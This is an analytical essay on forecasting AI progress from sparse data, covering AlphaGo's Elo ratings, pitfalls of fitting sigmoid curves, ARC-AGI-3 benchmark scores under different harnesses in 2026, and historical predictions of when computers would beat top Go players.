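The forecast is almost exactly right for the online games, but about 800 points too high by October 2017. A program with the forecast rating of 6,000 would be expected to win 99 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Zero.

The older trend in computer Go would have given worse forecasts. Researchers disagree about how fast programs improved before AlphaGo, but 200 Elo points a year is a reasonable round figure. That is about one rank a year at the top of the amateur scale, if ranks near 7 dan are about 200 points wide, as a forum member estimates in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. The rate estimated from two AlphaGo observations was seven times as fast. Adding 200 points a year to AlphaGo Lee's rating gives about 3,900 at the turn of 2017 and 4,060 that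 October, which is 960 points too low for Master and 1,130 too low for Zero.

A forecaster who ignored the second AlphaGo rating and relied on the old rate would have made a larger error than one who used it. The old rate is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, that the early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

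### Why the near hit doesn't validate the method

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough size for the expected error. Taking five months as one period, the record contains a single change, so m is 1. The online games were 1.9 periods after the Lee match, and the announcement of Zero was 3.8 periods after it. Two ratings are too few to estimate K, the typical size of the random part of a five-month gain. If K were 200 points, the typical forecast error would be about 470 points for Master and 850 for Zero. The 815-point miss for Zero would then be ordinary, and the 12-point miss for Master would be luck.

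A K of 200 may be too low. If Elo ratings had the same relationship between speed and noise as Farmer and Lafond's technologies, K would be about 700 points per five months, and the typical errors would be 1,600 and 3,000. The comparison is crude, because Elo ratings need not behave like the logarithms of costs, but a better one is hard to find with so few observations.

A small K and unusually steady progress by AlphaGo cannot explain both the near hit and the error for Zero. For an error of 12 points to be typical at the turn of 2017, K would have to be about 5. The typical error for Zero would then be around 20 points, and the actual error was 40 times that.

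The near hit also depends on the choice of date. Master's rating can be dated to the online games or to the match against Ke Jie, and the line rises by 570 points between the two. Zero's date is also uncertain, because DeepMind published its results in October 2017 but training must have finished earlier. The line reaches Zero's rating of 5,185 in March 2017. If Zero was ready by then, the extrapolation was right about that version too, but if it was ready only in the summer, the forecast was several hundred points too high.

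AlphaGo Zero's rating at a given date depended heavily on how long DeepMind had trained it. Silver and Hassabis report that it started from random play, beat the Lee version 100 games to 0 after three days of training, and surpassed Master after 40 days. It improved many times faster during those 40 days than AlphaGo did from one version to the next, so a forecaster who mixed the two kinds of measurement would get a meaningless slope.

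The forecast is also no longer close if strength is measured in handicap stones. According to Okun, David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, told the 2017 summit in China that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo therefore gained three stones in five months and another three in the nine and a half months up to the online games, so its rate of improvement fell by almost half. Someone who extended the earlier rate would have expected Master to be nearly six stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, almost twice the gain that DeepMind measured.

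The two scales give different results because a stone was worth about 200 Elo points between the first pair of versions and 370 between the next. Stones may be the worse scale here. Silver warned that these handicaps do not necessarily convert into human ones, and professionals at the summit suggested that AlphaGo plays slowly when it is ahead, so a weaker version might waste its extra stones less safely than a human would. But a forecaster could not have known from the first two ratings which scale would produce a straight line. The same uncertainty affects chess, where some of Princeton CITP's readers argued that a linear rise in Elo should count as an exponential rise in quality.

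### Changed hardware and self-play

Farmer and Lafond mention that it is hard to find units that keep the same meaning over time. Televisions, for example, became much better as well as cheaper, so their price alone understates the progress. AlphaGo's ratings have a similar problem, because the hardware changed between versions. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee on 48 of Google's own chips. Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four of those chips. Okun reports that Master used a tenth of the computation of AlphaGo Lee.

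The gain from Lee to Master would presumably have been larger on equal hardware, and the 595-point gain from Fan to Lee reflects both a change of chips and improvements to the program, in unknown proportions. Hardware differences also confound the older record. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at a November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui.

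Training methods changed too. DeepMind trained Master's networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, rather than on human games, and trained Zero's entirely on its own games. Silver and Hassabis credit the change of algorithm for most of Zero's gain in strength and efficiency. Farmer and Lafond's model can use past changes to forecast future ones because it assumes that the same process produces every yearly change. It is not clear that this assumption holds for a switch of chips, a new source of training games and a redesigned network.

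Like KataGo's ratings, AlphaGo's may be inflated because they rely heavily on games between versions of the same program. A new version may have learned to exploit its predecessor's habits without improving as much against anyone else. In the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock*, pasky wrote that a 75% win rate in self-play often shrinks to 52% against other opponents. In Elo terms, that would reduce a gain of 191 points to 14. These figures are a rule of thumb, and nobody has published a comparable correction for AlphaGo.

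Games against humans cannot establish how strong the best Go programs are. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017), on AlphaGo Zero's successor, notes that Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above those of the best human players. At a gap of 1,500 points, a human would win about one game in 5,600.

The Lee version did play a strong human, and there was a large discrepancy between the result and its self-play rating. In March 2016, shortly after the Seoul match, DeepMind showed a chart that rated this version at roughly 4,500, with a warning that the ratings came from self-play. Another member of the forum, Uberdude, pointed out in the same thread (2016) that even a rating of 4,000 fitted the match poorly. If Lee was rated 3,500, a program rated 4,000 would have had a 78% chance of winning 5–0, and one rated 4,500 would have lost at least one game in fewer than 2% of matches. The later figure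 of 3,739 is much more plausible, since it gives AlphaGo an expected score of about 80% against Lee.

That revision matters for the extrapolation because a forecaster in spring 2016 would have had the chart but not the later figure. A rise from 3,144 to 4,500 in five months is 271 points a month. Extending that rate to the turn of 2017 gives Master a rating of about 7,080, which is more than 2,200 points too high, and extending it to October gives 9,650. The near hit was only possible with a rating that DeepMind published after Master had played.

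When a trend is drawn through only two ratings, an error in the later one shifts both the starting point of the forecast and its slope. If the ratings are five months apart and the forecast looks 19 months ahead, an error of 100 points in AlphaGo Lee's rating becomes an error of 480 points in the forecast. If the ratings had been 20 months apart, the same error would have shifted the forecast by 195 points.

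## Why early points do not show where a curve will bend

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same. But progress often slows as it approaches a limit, and a forecaster can know the current slope accurately without knowing when the slowdown will come. Many forecasters therefore fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs faster and faster up to an inflection point, then levels off towards a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why these curves often fit a completed series well but give poor forecasts of an unfinished one.

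### The logistic equation

The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve, which follows this equation:

y′(t) = k × (1 − y(t)/L) × y(t)

Here y is the growing quantity, such as the total number of cases in an epidemic, y′ is its rate of change, k is the initial growth rate, and L is the ceiling. The part in brackets is the damping term, which slows growth as y rises. While y is small compared with L, the damping term is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = k × y, which is exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling, y still grows at 99% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling, it grows at 50% of that rate, and the curve reaches its inflection point.

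Dividing the equation by y gives the proportional growth rate, k × (1 − y/L). Plotted against y, this rate is a straight line that starts at k and falls to zero at y = L. Early measurements all lie near the left end of the line, so they give a clear estimate of k, but a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate of L.

In principle, three exact measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and the values at three equally spaced times are 1, 1.980 and 3.883. If the third measurement is 1% too low, the curve through the three points has a ceiling of about 49. If it is 1% too high, percentage growth seems to rise slightly, and no logistic curve with a ceiling fits the points. The estimated growth rate, k, changes by only about 1.5% either way.

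The situation reverses late in the process. Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Daly and colleagues on a similar growth model, in which data from after the inflection point gave a good estimate of L but a poor one of k.

### Ceilings that perfect data cannot separate

More accurate measurements would solve this problem only if the process really were logistic. Sandberg and colleagues show what can happen otherwise by replacing the damping term with a different one:

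y′(t) = k × min(1, 2 − 2y(t)/L) × y(t)

The "min" selects the smaller of the two values. When y is below L/2, the second value is greater than 1, so the damping term is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Once y passes L/2, growth begins to slow. The table shows when this happens for the four plotted ceilings, if y starts at 0.01 and k is 1.

| Ceiling (L) | Value of y when growth begins to slow | Time when growth begins to slow |
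|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

All four curves are identical up to time 3.2. Even with unlimited perfect measurements from before then, a forecaster could not tell which ceiling was right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind could determine it, and here the ceiling L is not identifiable from data below L/2. A forecaster could still estimate L by fitting an ordinary logistic curve to the early data, but the estimate would come from the assumed shape of the curve.

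In this example, the height of the ceiling is much more uncertain than the date of the bend. Doubling the ceiling delays the bend by one doubling time, and raising it tenfold delays the bend by a little over three. A forecaster who knew the ceiling to within a factor of ten from other evidence could therefore give a fairly useful range of dates.

The sudden start of the damping is artificial, but Sandberg and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated infection. They split a population into groups of 10% and 90% that differed in immunity and in the delay before an infected person became infectious. Two quite different sets of values produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then very different outbreaks. New technologies can behave similarly if the first users differ from the majority, because early sales contain little information about people who haven't started buying.

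### Turning points that move with the date of the forecast

In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as the outbreak progressed. The true inflection point came at about time 20. Until then, each fit put it close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster would have repeatedly predicted that the epidemic was about to reach its inflection point.

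Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. This is a reasonable guess if the current level is the only guide to the scale of the process. But a logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, so the guess implies that the curve is bending now.

Oil forecasters have made the same kind of error for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He and many later forecasters treated yearly production as a bell-shaped curve, whose peak is the inflection point of the total extracted so far. Sandberg and colleagues plot many predictions that global production would soon peak, made while production kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to think that a limit exists, since oil is finite.

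COVID-19 forecasts often had the same bias. In July 2020, Peipei Wang and three co-authors predicted that infections would peak in late October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many.

These examples are weaker evidence than Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Sandberg and colleagues chose them as illustrations, some of the oil forecasts did not use a fitted sigmoid, and no curve with a single bend could have predicted the later waves of infection. The examples do not show how often sigmoid forecasts fail, but the simulation gives a reason to expect the errors to be in the same direction.

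### Partial remedies

The simplest solution is to avoid forecasting from fitted sigmoids. Sandberg and colleagues consider this principled but often impractical, because governments and businesses have to act before the curve has bent. They mainly advise using as much knowledge as possible about the process that produced the data.

The researchers tested how much knowing the growth rate, k, helps in estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve. In each of 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy measurements taken early on a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, but the standard deviation was larger when k was known, at 0.19 compared with 0.14. If those figures describe the spread between trials, a typical estimate missed by about the same amount either way, and knowing k mainly removed the tendency to guess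 too low. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. A forecaster who ignored the data and chose the middle of that range would have been exactly right.

A forecaster who knows that the curve is symmetric can estimate its ceiling by doubling the height of the inflection point. But this works only after the curve has bent, and many processes slow down less evenly than they speed up.

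Sometimes the ceiling is known in advance. A disease cannot infect more than the whole population, and a test score cannot exceed 100%. For epidemics, a standard formula gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/R₀ of the population, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects. But R₀ is hard to measure early on, and the result is 50% if R₀ is 2 and 67% if it is 3. Tátrai and Várallyay suggested that forecasts become reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the ceiling is itself an estimate, and that Tátrai and Várallyay's own COVID-19 ceilings were far too low.

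When the ceiling is unknown, one recommendation is to treat an early estimate of it as a lower bound. Theodore Modis suggested fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Treating the estimate as a lower bound makes sense if damping starts gently and strengthens later, but if growth meets strong resistance from the beginning, the estimate may be an upper bound. The estimated date of the inflection point is also best read as a lower bound, but the forecaster learns from this only that the bend may not have come yet.

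### A score near zero

At the other end of the curve, a forecaster may know the ceiling but have little idea when the rise will start or how steep it will be. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went through such a stage in 2026. The test consists of small computer games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put the best AI score at 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through these scores would have been flat or slightly falling.

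The scoring rule helped keep the models' scores low. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes five times as many actions as the human gets 4% for the level, and one that takes two and a half times as many gets 16%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize also planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the human. A model that works out most of a level but runs out of actions gets nothing, the same as a model that acts at random.

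Every early score was also lower than what a model would earn by playing a single game perfectly. The test has 135 games (ARC Prize calls them "environments"), so if they count equally, each is worth at least 0.74 percentage points. The gap between 0.43% and 0.18% may therefore depend on a few easy levels, and it's weak evidence about which model was closer to a breakthrough.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 because these record what a model tried and why, as well as the result. A forecaster could look in them for partial progress, such as a model learning what a control does without finishing the level. To predict a date from this, the forecaster would still have to guess how much partial progress leads to a solution.

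### Three forecasts from the same two scores

Scores rose quickly during the summer. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest later figure is 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, takes from results ARC Prize published on 4 December.

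These scores all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same basic set-up.

Imagine a forecaster in late July who has only the March and July records, 0.50% and 30.16%. The table extends them in three ways.

| Assumption | Forecast for 3 September | Forecast for 4 December |
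|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points per day | 40% | 63% |
| Exponential growth | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 66% | 98% |
| Best reported score | 62.7% | 81.2% |

The exponential forecast becomes impossible within six weeks. The straight line is 22 points too low in September and 18 points too low in December. The logistic curve comes close in September but is 17 points too high in December, even though its ceiling is known. Progress may have slowed more gradually near the top than a symmetric curve allows, or some games may be especially hard with the Standard harness's limited memory. We cannot tell from two scores which curve is right, and the logistic curve's close forecast for September may be luck, as the close forecast for AlphaGo Master probably was.

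The logistic forecast also depends heavily on the score near zero. If the best model had scored 0.05% in March, less than half a percentage point lower, the same calculation would have forecast 81% for September. A handful of levels could account for that difference, but it would make the rise look much steeper.

In July, Alberto extended the line through the early scores and concluded that models would reach the top of the test's scale by the end of the year. The record reported in December on the Standard harness was still well short of that. Even so, the forecast was much closer to the outcome than any forecast someone could have made from the spring scores alone.

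It's also unclear how much of the rise reflects general ability. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less. Scores can rise steeply after a test's release partly because developers learn what the test requires.

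### The same model under different conditions

The harness can raise a model's score from near the bottom of the scale to the middle, or even to the top. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold gain. The tripling in OpenAI's title fits better with Sol's 13.3% on the games ARC Prize has made public, so the 38.3% and the 7.8% probably come from different sets of games.

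That 13.3% appears in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports about 99% on the public games using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. The harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and success on public games may not carry over to unseen ones. In a test at launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one.

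A score near zero can mean that a model lacks the ability, or that it has most of the ability but lacks some small support, such as a better memory. The missing support can be added within weeks, but a series of low scores doesn't show which problem the model has. An observation therefore has to include the conditions of the test, just as a record of AlphaGo's results has to include its hardware.

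### What costs and ratings add

Near 0% or 100%, very different performances get almost the same percentage score. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings for how much it reasons when it used ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. On the Standard harness, its scores at the same settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

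A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, a gain of 7.6 points. Faisal reports that it scored 100% with the adapter, a gain of only 0.1 points because there was almost no room left to improve. Each level's score is also capped at 100%, so some differences in efficiency don't affect the score. According to ARC Prize, Astra with the adapter and at its maximum setting used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A model that used half as many actions as Astra would gain nothing on levels where Astra already scored 100%.

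Cost can still separate systems with top scores. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% for $17,332 at its maximum setting and 96.7% for $23,457 with reasoning switched off. The scores are nearly equal, but the second run cost 35% more. Even if future models all score 100%, the cost of doing so can keep falling. Evaluators can also fix the budget and compare scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries that had $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

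Cost is less useful at the bottom of the scale, because a score of zero gives zero points per dollar at any price. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a company's discounts. Cost comparisons with people depend on which costs are included. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the energy used by the brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

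A rating scale has no fixed floor or ceiling. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, on which Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67 points. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means an expected score of about 60% in a direct comparison. The lead is unlikely to be chance, because the two models' 95% intervals (1,246 to 1,297 and 1,176 to 1,232, respectively) do not overlap. A better model could score well above 1,300, whereas on a test with a maximum score, further improvements would eventually stop showing up in the results.

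The rating shows only how models compare with each other. The top-rated model may still build scenes that nobody would use, and a rise of 100 points does not show which new tasks a model can complete. If every model fails every task, a rating adds no information to their scores of zero. Adding easier tasks would reveal differences between the models, but a forecaster would still have to judge how progress on those tasks relates to progress on the harder ones.

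## What people forecast before and after the Fan Hui match

For almost twenty years before AlphaGo beat the best Go players, people had been forecasting when a computer would do so. Some extended a trend, others reasoned from chess, and many simply named a number of years. The forecasts ranged from a few years to more than a century, and the people who came closest were not always right for the reasons they gave.

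### Early guesses and trend lines

In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the New York Times suggested that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go (quoted in *Notch one more for computers*). The same year, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts for their predictions. John Tromp, a researcher and an amateur of about 1 dan, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp won the deciding match in 2010 by four games to nil, then lost a new match to the program Zen in January 2012 by three games to one. His forecast was correct, but it might have failed if the deadline had been a year or so later.

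Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, said in 2007 that a machine could reach the top level of Go in about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later. But Hsu expected the kind of search that Deep Blue had used to succeed, and he doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role. AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search. Scoring forecasts only by date would place Hsu's near the top despite his mistake about the method.

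Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, used a single game to estimate when a computer would beat a professional. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, and Kim thought a game at eight stones would also be hard. One of MoGo's programmers said that with double the computing power, the program beat its former self 63% of the time. Hearn took that to be worth half a stone, so a full stone required four times the computing power, or about four years of Moore's law. Closing a gap of eight stones would then take 32 years, until 2040.

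Hearn acknowledged that his calculation was optimistic in assuming that gains against a weaker copy of the same program would carry over to other opponents, and pessimistic in assuming that nobody would improve the algorithms. He found 32 years surprisingly long when ten seemed intuitively reasonable, and thought better algorithms might shorten it by a decade. A program beat Lee less than eight years after the MoGo game. Each step of the calculation was sensible, but it left out the two most important factors, new methods and a sponsor willing to buy far more hardware than Moore's law would have provided.

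By 2012 forecasters had several years of ranks to extrapolate from. On KGS, an online Go server, the program Zen was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. In March 2012 a member of a Go forum wrote in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that Zen had reached 5 dan in fast games in June 2011 and in slower games about six months later. If progress stayed steady, he wrote, a program would reach 7 dan in the slower games that September. According to Brundage, an experimental version of Zen was still only briefly in the 7-dan range in January 2016. The forum member was forecasting just six months ahead, but progress slowed almost immediately.

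In 2011, Yamashita forecast that superhuman play was four years away. His forecast was much more accurate, although it was based on the same kind of trend. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have changed his date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015, after the slowdown. His original forecast was off by only a year partly because DeepMind's unexpected entry into the field made up for existing programs improving more slowly than he expected.

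Experts forecasting without a trend line did worse. In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with a meeting that more than thirty winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. On one panel, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, recalled that his colleagues had once been too optimistic about chess. The moderator then asked for a show of hands on how many years Go would take, starting at 90 and working down. Only one person chose less than ten. The vote is a poor measure of what the audience believed, because Thompson's story may have pushed people towards later dates and some probably took "ten years" to include anything sooner.

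### Why the same trend gave 2018 and 2024

Two forecasts from 2014 became well known after AlphaGo's victory because both put such a win about ten years away. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Alan Levinovitz of Wired magazine asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even this might be too optimistic.

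Bostrom's rate was reasonable, but his forecast also depended on how far programs still had to go. At one dan a year, his decade implies a gap of about ten ranks. Programs at the time were playing exhibition games against professionals with a four-stone handicap. If that was the true gap, the same rate would have closed it in four years, by 2018. The world's best players were stronger than the professionals in those exhibitions, so four stones was probably too few, but neighbouring professional ranks are much closer in strength than neighbouring amateur ranks. Uncertainty about the gap could therefore change the forecast by several years, even if everyone agreed on the rate.

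Coulom's answer is hard to score because he gave no probabilities. If he meant an even chance within ten years, with the same chance of success each year, then the probability that a program would beat a professional without a handicap in the 19 months before the Fan Hui match was about 10%. On that reading, the result was a surprise for Coulom, but he should expect a surprise like it in about one of every ten such forecasts.

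Readers of a blog that reprinted part of *The Mystery of Go* in May 2014 came close to identifying what would change. One asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, the approach DeepMind used, though he did not expect it to match the best programs. Another thought ten years should be enough but found it hard to tell, because the budget for Go research was so small. Progress up to then had come from a few programmers with modest computers, so a forecaster who extended the trend was also assuming that no large company would take an interest.

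In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led development of a near-perfect program for a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said at most five years. Alex Champandard reported that game AI experts at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage used these examples to dispute the common claim that experts had expected Go to take another decade. He knew of no rigorous survey and thought the claim was based on selected opinions. His own examples were also selected, and he published them after the Fan Hui result, so they show only that experts disagreed.

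### The Metaculus question that opened too late

The first forecasts with dates and probabilities come from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. On 22 December 2015, a user asked whether an AI would beat a professional at Go in 2016. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in October, but hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew. When *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) closed on 1 March 2016, 131 people had taken part and the community's probability was 90%.

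Accounts differ about the probability before DeepMind's announcement on 27 January. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) puts it at 30%, while people in a later online discussion put it at about 20%. The score that Metaculus gives the community for this question, −4.4, offers a way to check. Metaculus's baseline score awards 100 × (1 + log2 p) points, where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages this over the life of the question. A forecast of 50% earns zero. The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the probability was constant in each period and 90% in the second, these starting values would give the following averages:

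| Probability before 27 January | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | −27 |
| 27% | −4 |
| 30% | +3 |

The score therefore fits a starting value of about 27%. The real forecasts must have varied within each period, and if the crowd took some days to reach 90%, the starting value would have to be slightly higher. The probability may have been 20% at some point, but it cannot have stayed there for most of the five weeks unless the later forecasts were higher than 90%.

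The jump to 90% is weaker evidence that AlphaGo was surprising than it is often taken to be, because the question covered only 2016. A forecaster who expected a program to beat a professional in 2017 or 2018 would also have given a low probability in December. Astral Codex Ten explains that the forecast did not go to 100% because people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. The match had also taken place in 2015, before the period the question covered. The 90% was mostly a forecast that AlphaGo or another program would beat some professional again in the next eleven months, which is much easier than beating Lee Sedol.

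### What people expected of the Lee match

On the day of the announcement, Nature published a set of predictions, which Scientific American reprinted in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Fan Hui and the referee, Toby Manning, had expected Fan to win in October. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave AlphaGo and Lee Sedol each a 50% chance of winning their match. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He pointed out that Deep Blue had needed eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov, although he thought AlphaGo might need only one or two. David Silver of DeepMind said the team would be very disappointed to lose, but that he had not bet on the match.

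Lee Sedol was more confident. Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* reports that he predicted a 5–0 win, or 4–1 at worst. He also thought AlphaGo was only slightly weaker than he was and might beat him within a couple of years. These statements are hard to reconcile. To have a 90% chance of winning at least four games out of five, a player needs about an 89% chance in each game, or a lead of some 360 Elo points. With a lead of 100 points, the chance of winning at least four is only about 41%.

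Go players mostly agreed with him about the winner. In a forum poll in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo and 10 thought it too close to call. AlphaGo's 20% share of the vote doesn't mean that voters gave it a 20% chance of winning. If every voter had given Lee a 60% chance, all of them would have chosen him.

The arguments in the thread were better than the poll. One member, seigenblues, noted that Fan was rated about 2,900 and Lee about 3,500, while DeepMind's own chart put AlphaGo at about 3,100. He saw no reason to expect steady progress over the next few months, because Go programs had typically improved in large jumps with long plateaus between them. Another, pookpooi, extrapolated from two estimates of AlphaGo's strength, about 3 dan in February 2015, based on weak evidence, and about 9 dan in October. If AlphaGo kept improving at a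 constant rate, he calculated, it would reach 13 dan by March, easily enough to win 5–0. If progress levelled off, he guessed it would reach 11 dan and win 3–2, and if progress was exponential, it would be off the scale.

All of pookpooi's curves favoured AlphaGo, so the choice of curve mattered less here than the decision to extrapolate at all. However, his first data point was second-hand, and another member pointed out that nobody knew whether the two versions had run on comparable machines. Charles Matthews replied that extrapolation was fun but not much more.

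The largest set of probabilities comes from *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. It opened on 2 February and attracted 1,224 forecasts from 571 people. The crowd's probability that AlphaGo would win was fairly stable from early February and stood at 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. On Metaculus it was 64%. The Good Judgment Open question closed at 98%, but by then AlphaGo had won the first two games and needed only one of the remaining three.

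Similar forecasts on two sites are weaker confirmation than they look, because the forecasters had read the same news and the same Nature paper and could see each other's forecasts. Metaculus also publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, according to its *FAQ*. A median hides how much people disagree, and some forecasters on both sites gave AlphaGo a chance of 20% or less.

One of the sceptics on Good Judgment Open was a superforecaster, Good Judgment's title for people with an unusually accurate record. He first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance, then lowered it to 5%. He reasoned that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had taken two games from AlphaGo. He also argued that chess computers had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to victory over Kasparov, while AlphaGo had only five months between its matches with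 Fan and Lee. Like Schaeffer, he used chess as his reference class, which contained only one case.

Another user asked him why DeepMind would choose March and put up a million dollars if its chances were so poor, when it could have waited until April or May. The superforecaster said he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. This decision probably hurt his forecast the most. The choice of date was one of the few public signs of what DeepMind's private tests had found. Publicity might have justified the match even at poor odds, but the date still warranted more than a small adjustment to his forecast. Shortly before the match, Cauwet and Teytaud argued in *Human vs Machine* that DeepMind's optimism might, by contrast, prove reliable, because DeepMind accepted that its October version would have lost to Lee and only DeepMind could test the new one.

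### Brundage's projection from hardware

On 8 March Brundage published a forecast based on how AlphaGo's strength varied with hardware, rather than on its past improvement or on chess. He plotted DeepMind's ratings of the October program against the number of graphics processors it used, then extended the line from two seconds per move to the rough equivalent of five minutes, which he considered closer to the conditions in Seoul. The line reached about 3,500, the rating he used for Lee. More time per move might therefore be enough to make the October program as strong as Lee, even without better algorithms.

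This was a clever way around the shortage of observations, because the hardware tests supplied many measurements of a single version. They could show how much extra computation improved the program's play, but not how fast DeepMind was improving the program.

The projection depends on the gains continuing at the same rate, which Brundage acknowledged might not happen. At the upper end of DeepMind's tests, going from 176 graphics processors to 280, an increase of about 60%, raised the rating by 28 points, from about 3,140 to 3,168. That is about 40 points per doubling of hardware. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings. At 40 points each, they would add about 300 points and bring AlphaGo to roughly 3,470. If each doubling added only half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed about 40 points, and its rating would level off near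 3,210.

Against an opponent rated 3,500, the higher figure gives AlphaGo a 42% chance of winning a five-game match, and the lower one gives it about 3%. Assuming five minutes per move was also generous. Each side had two hours and made about 140 moves in the fifth game, which is less than a minute per move, plus up to another minute for moves in overtime. At one minute per move, the more favourable calculation gives a rating of about 3,370.

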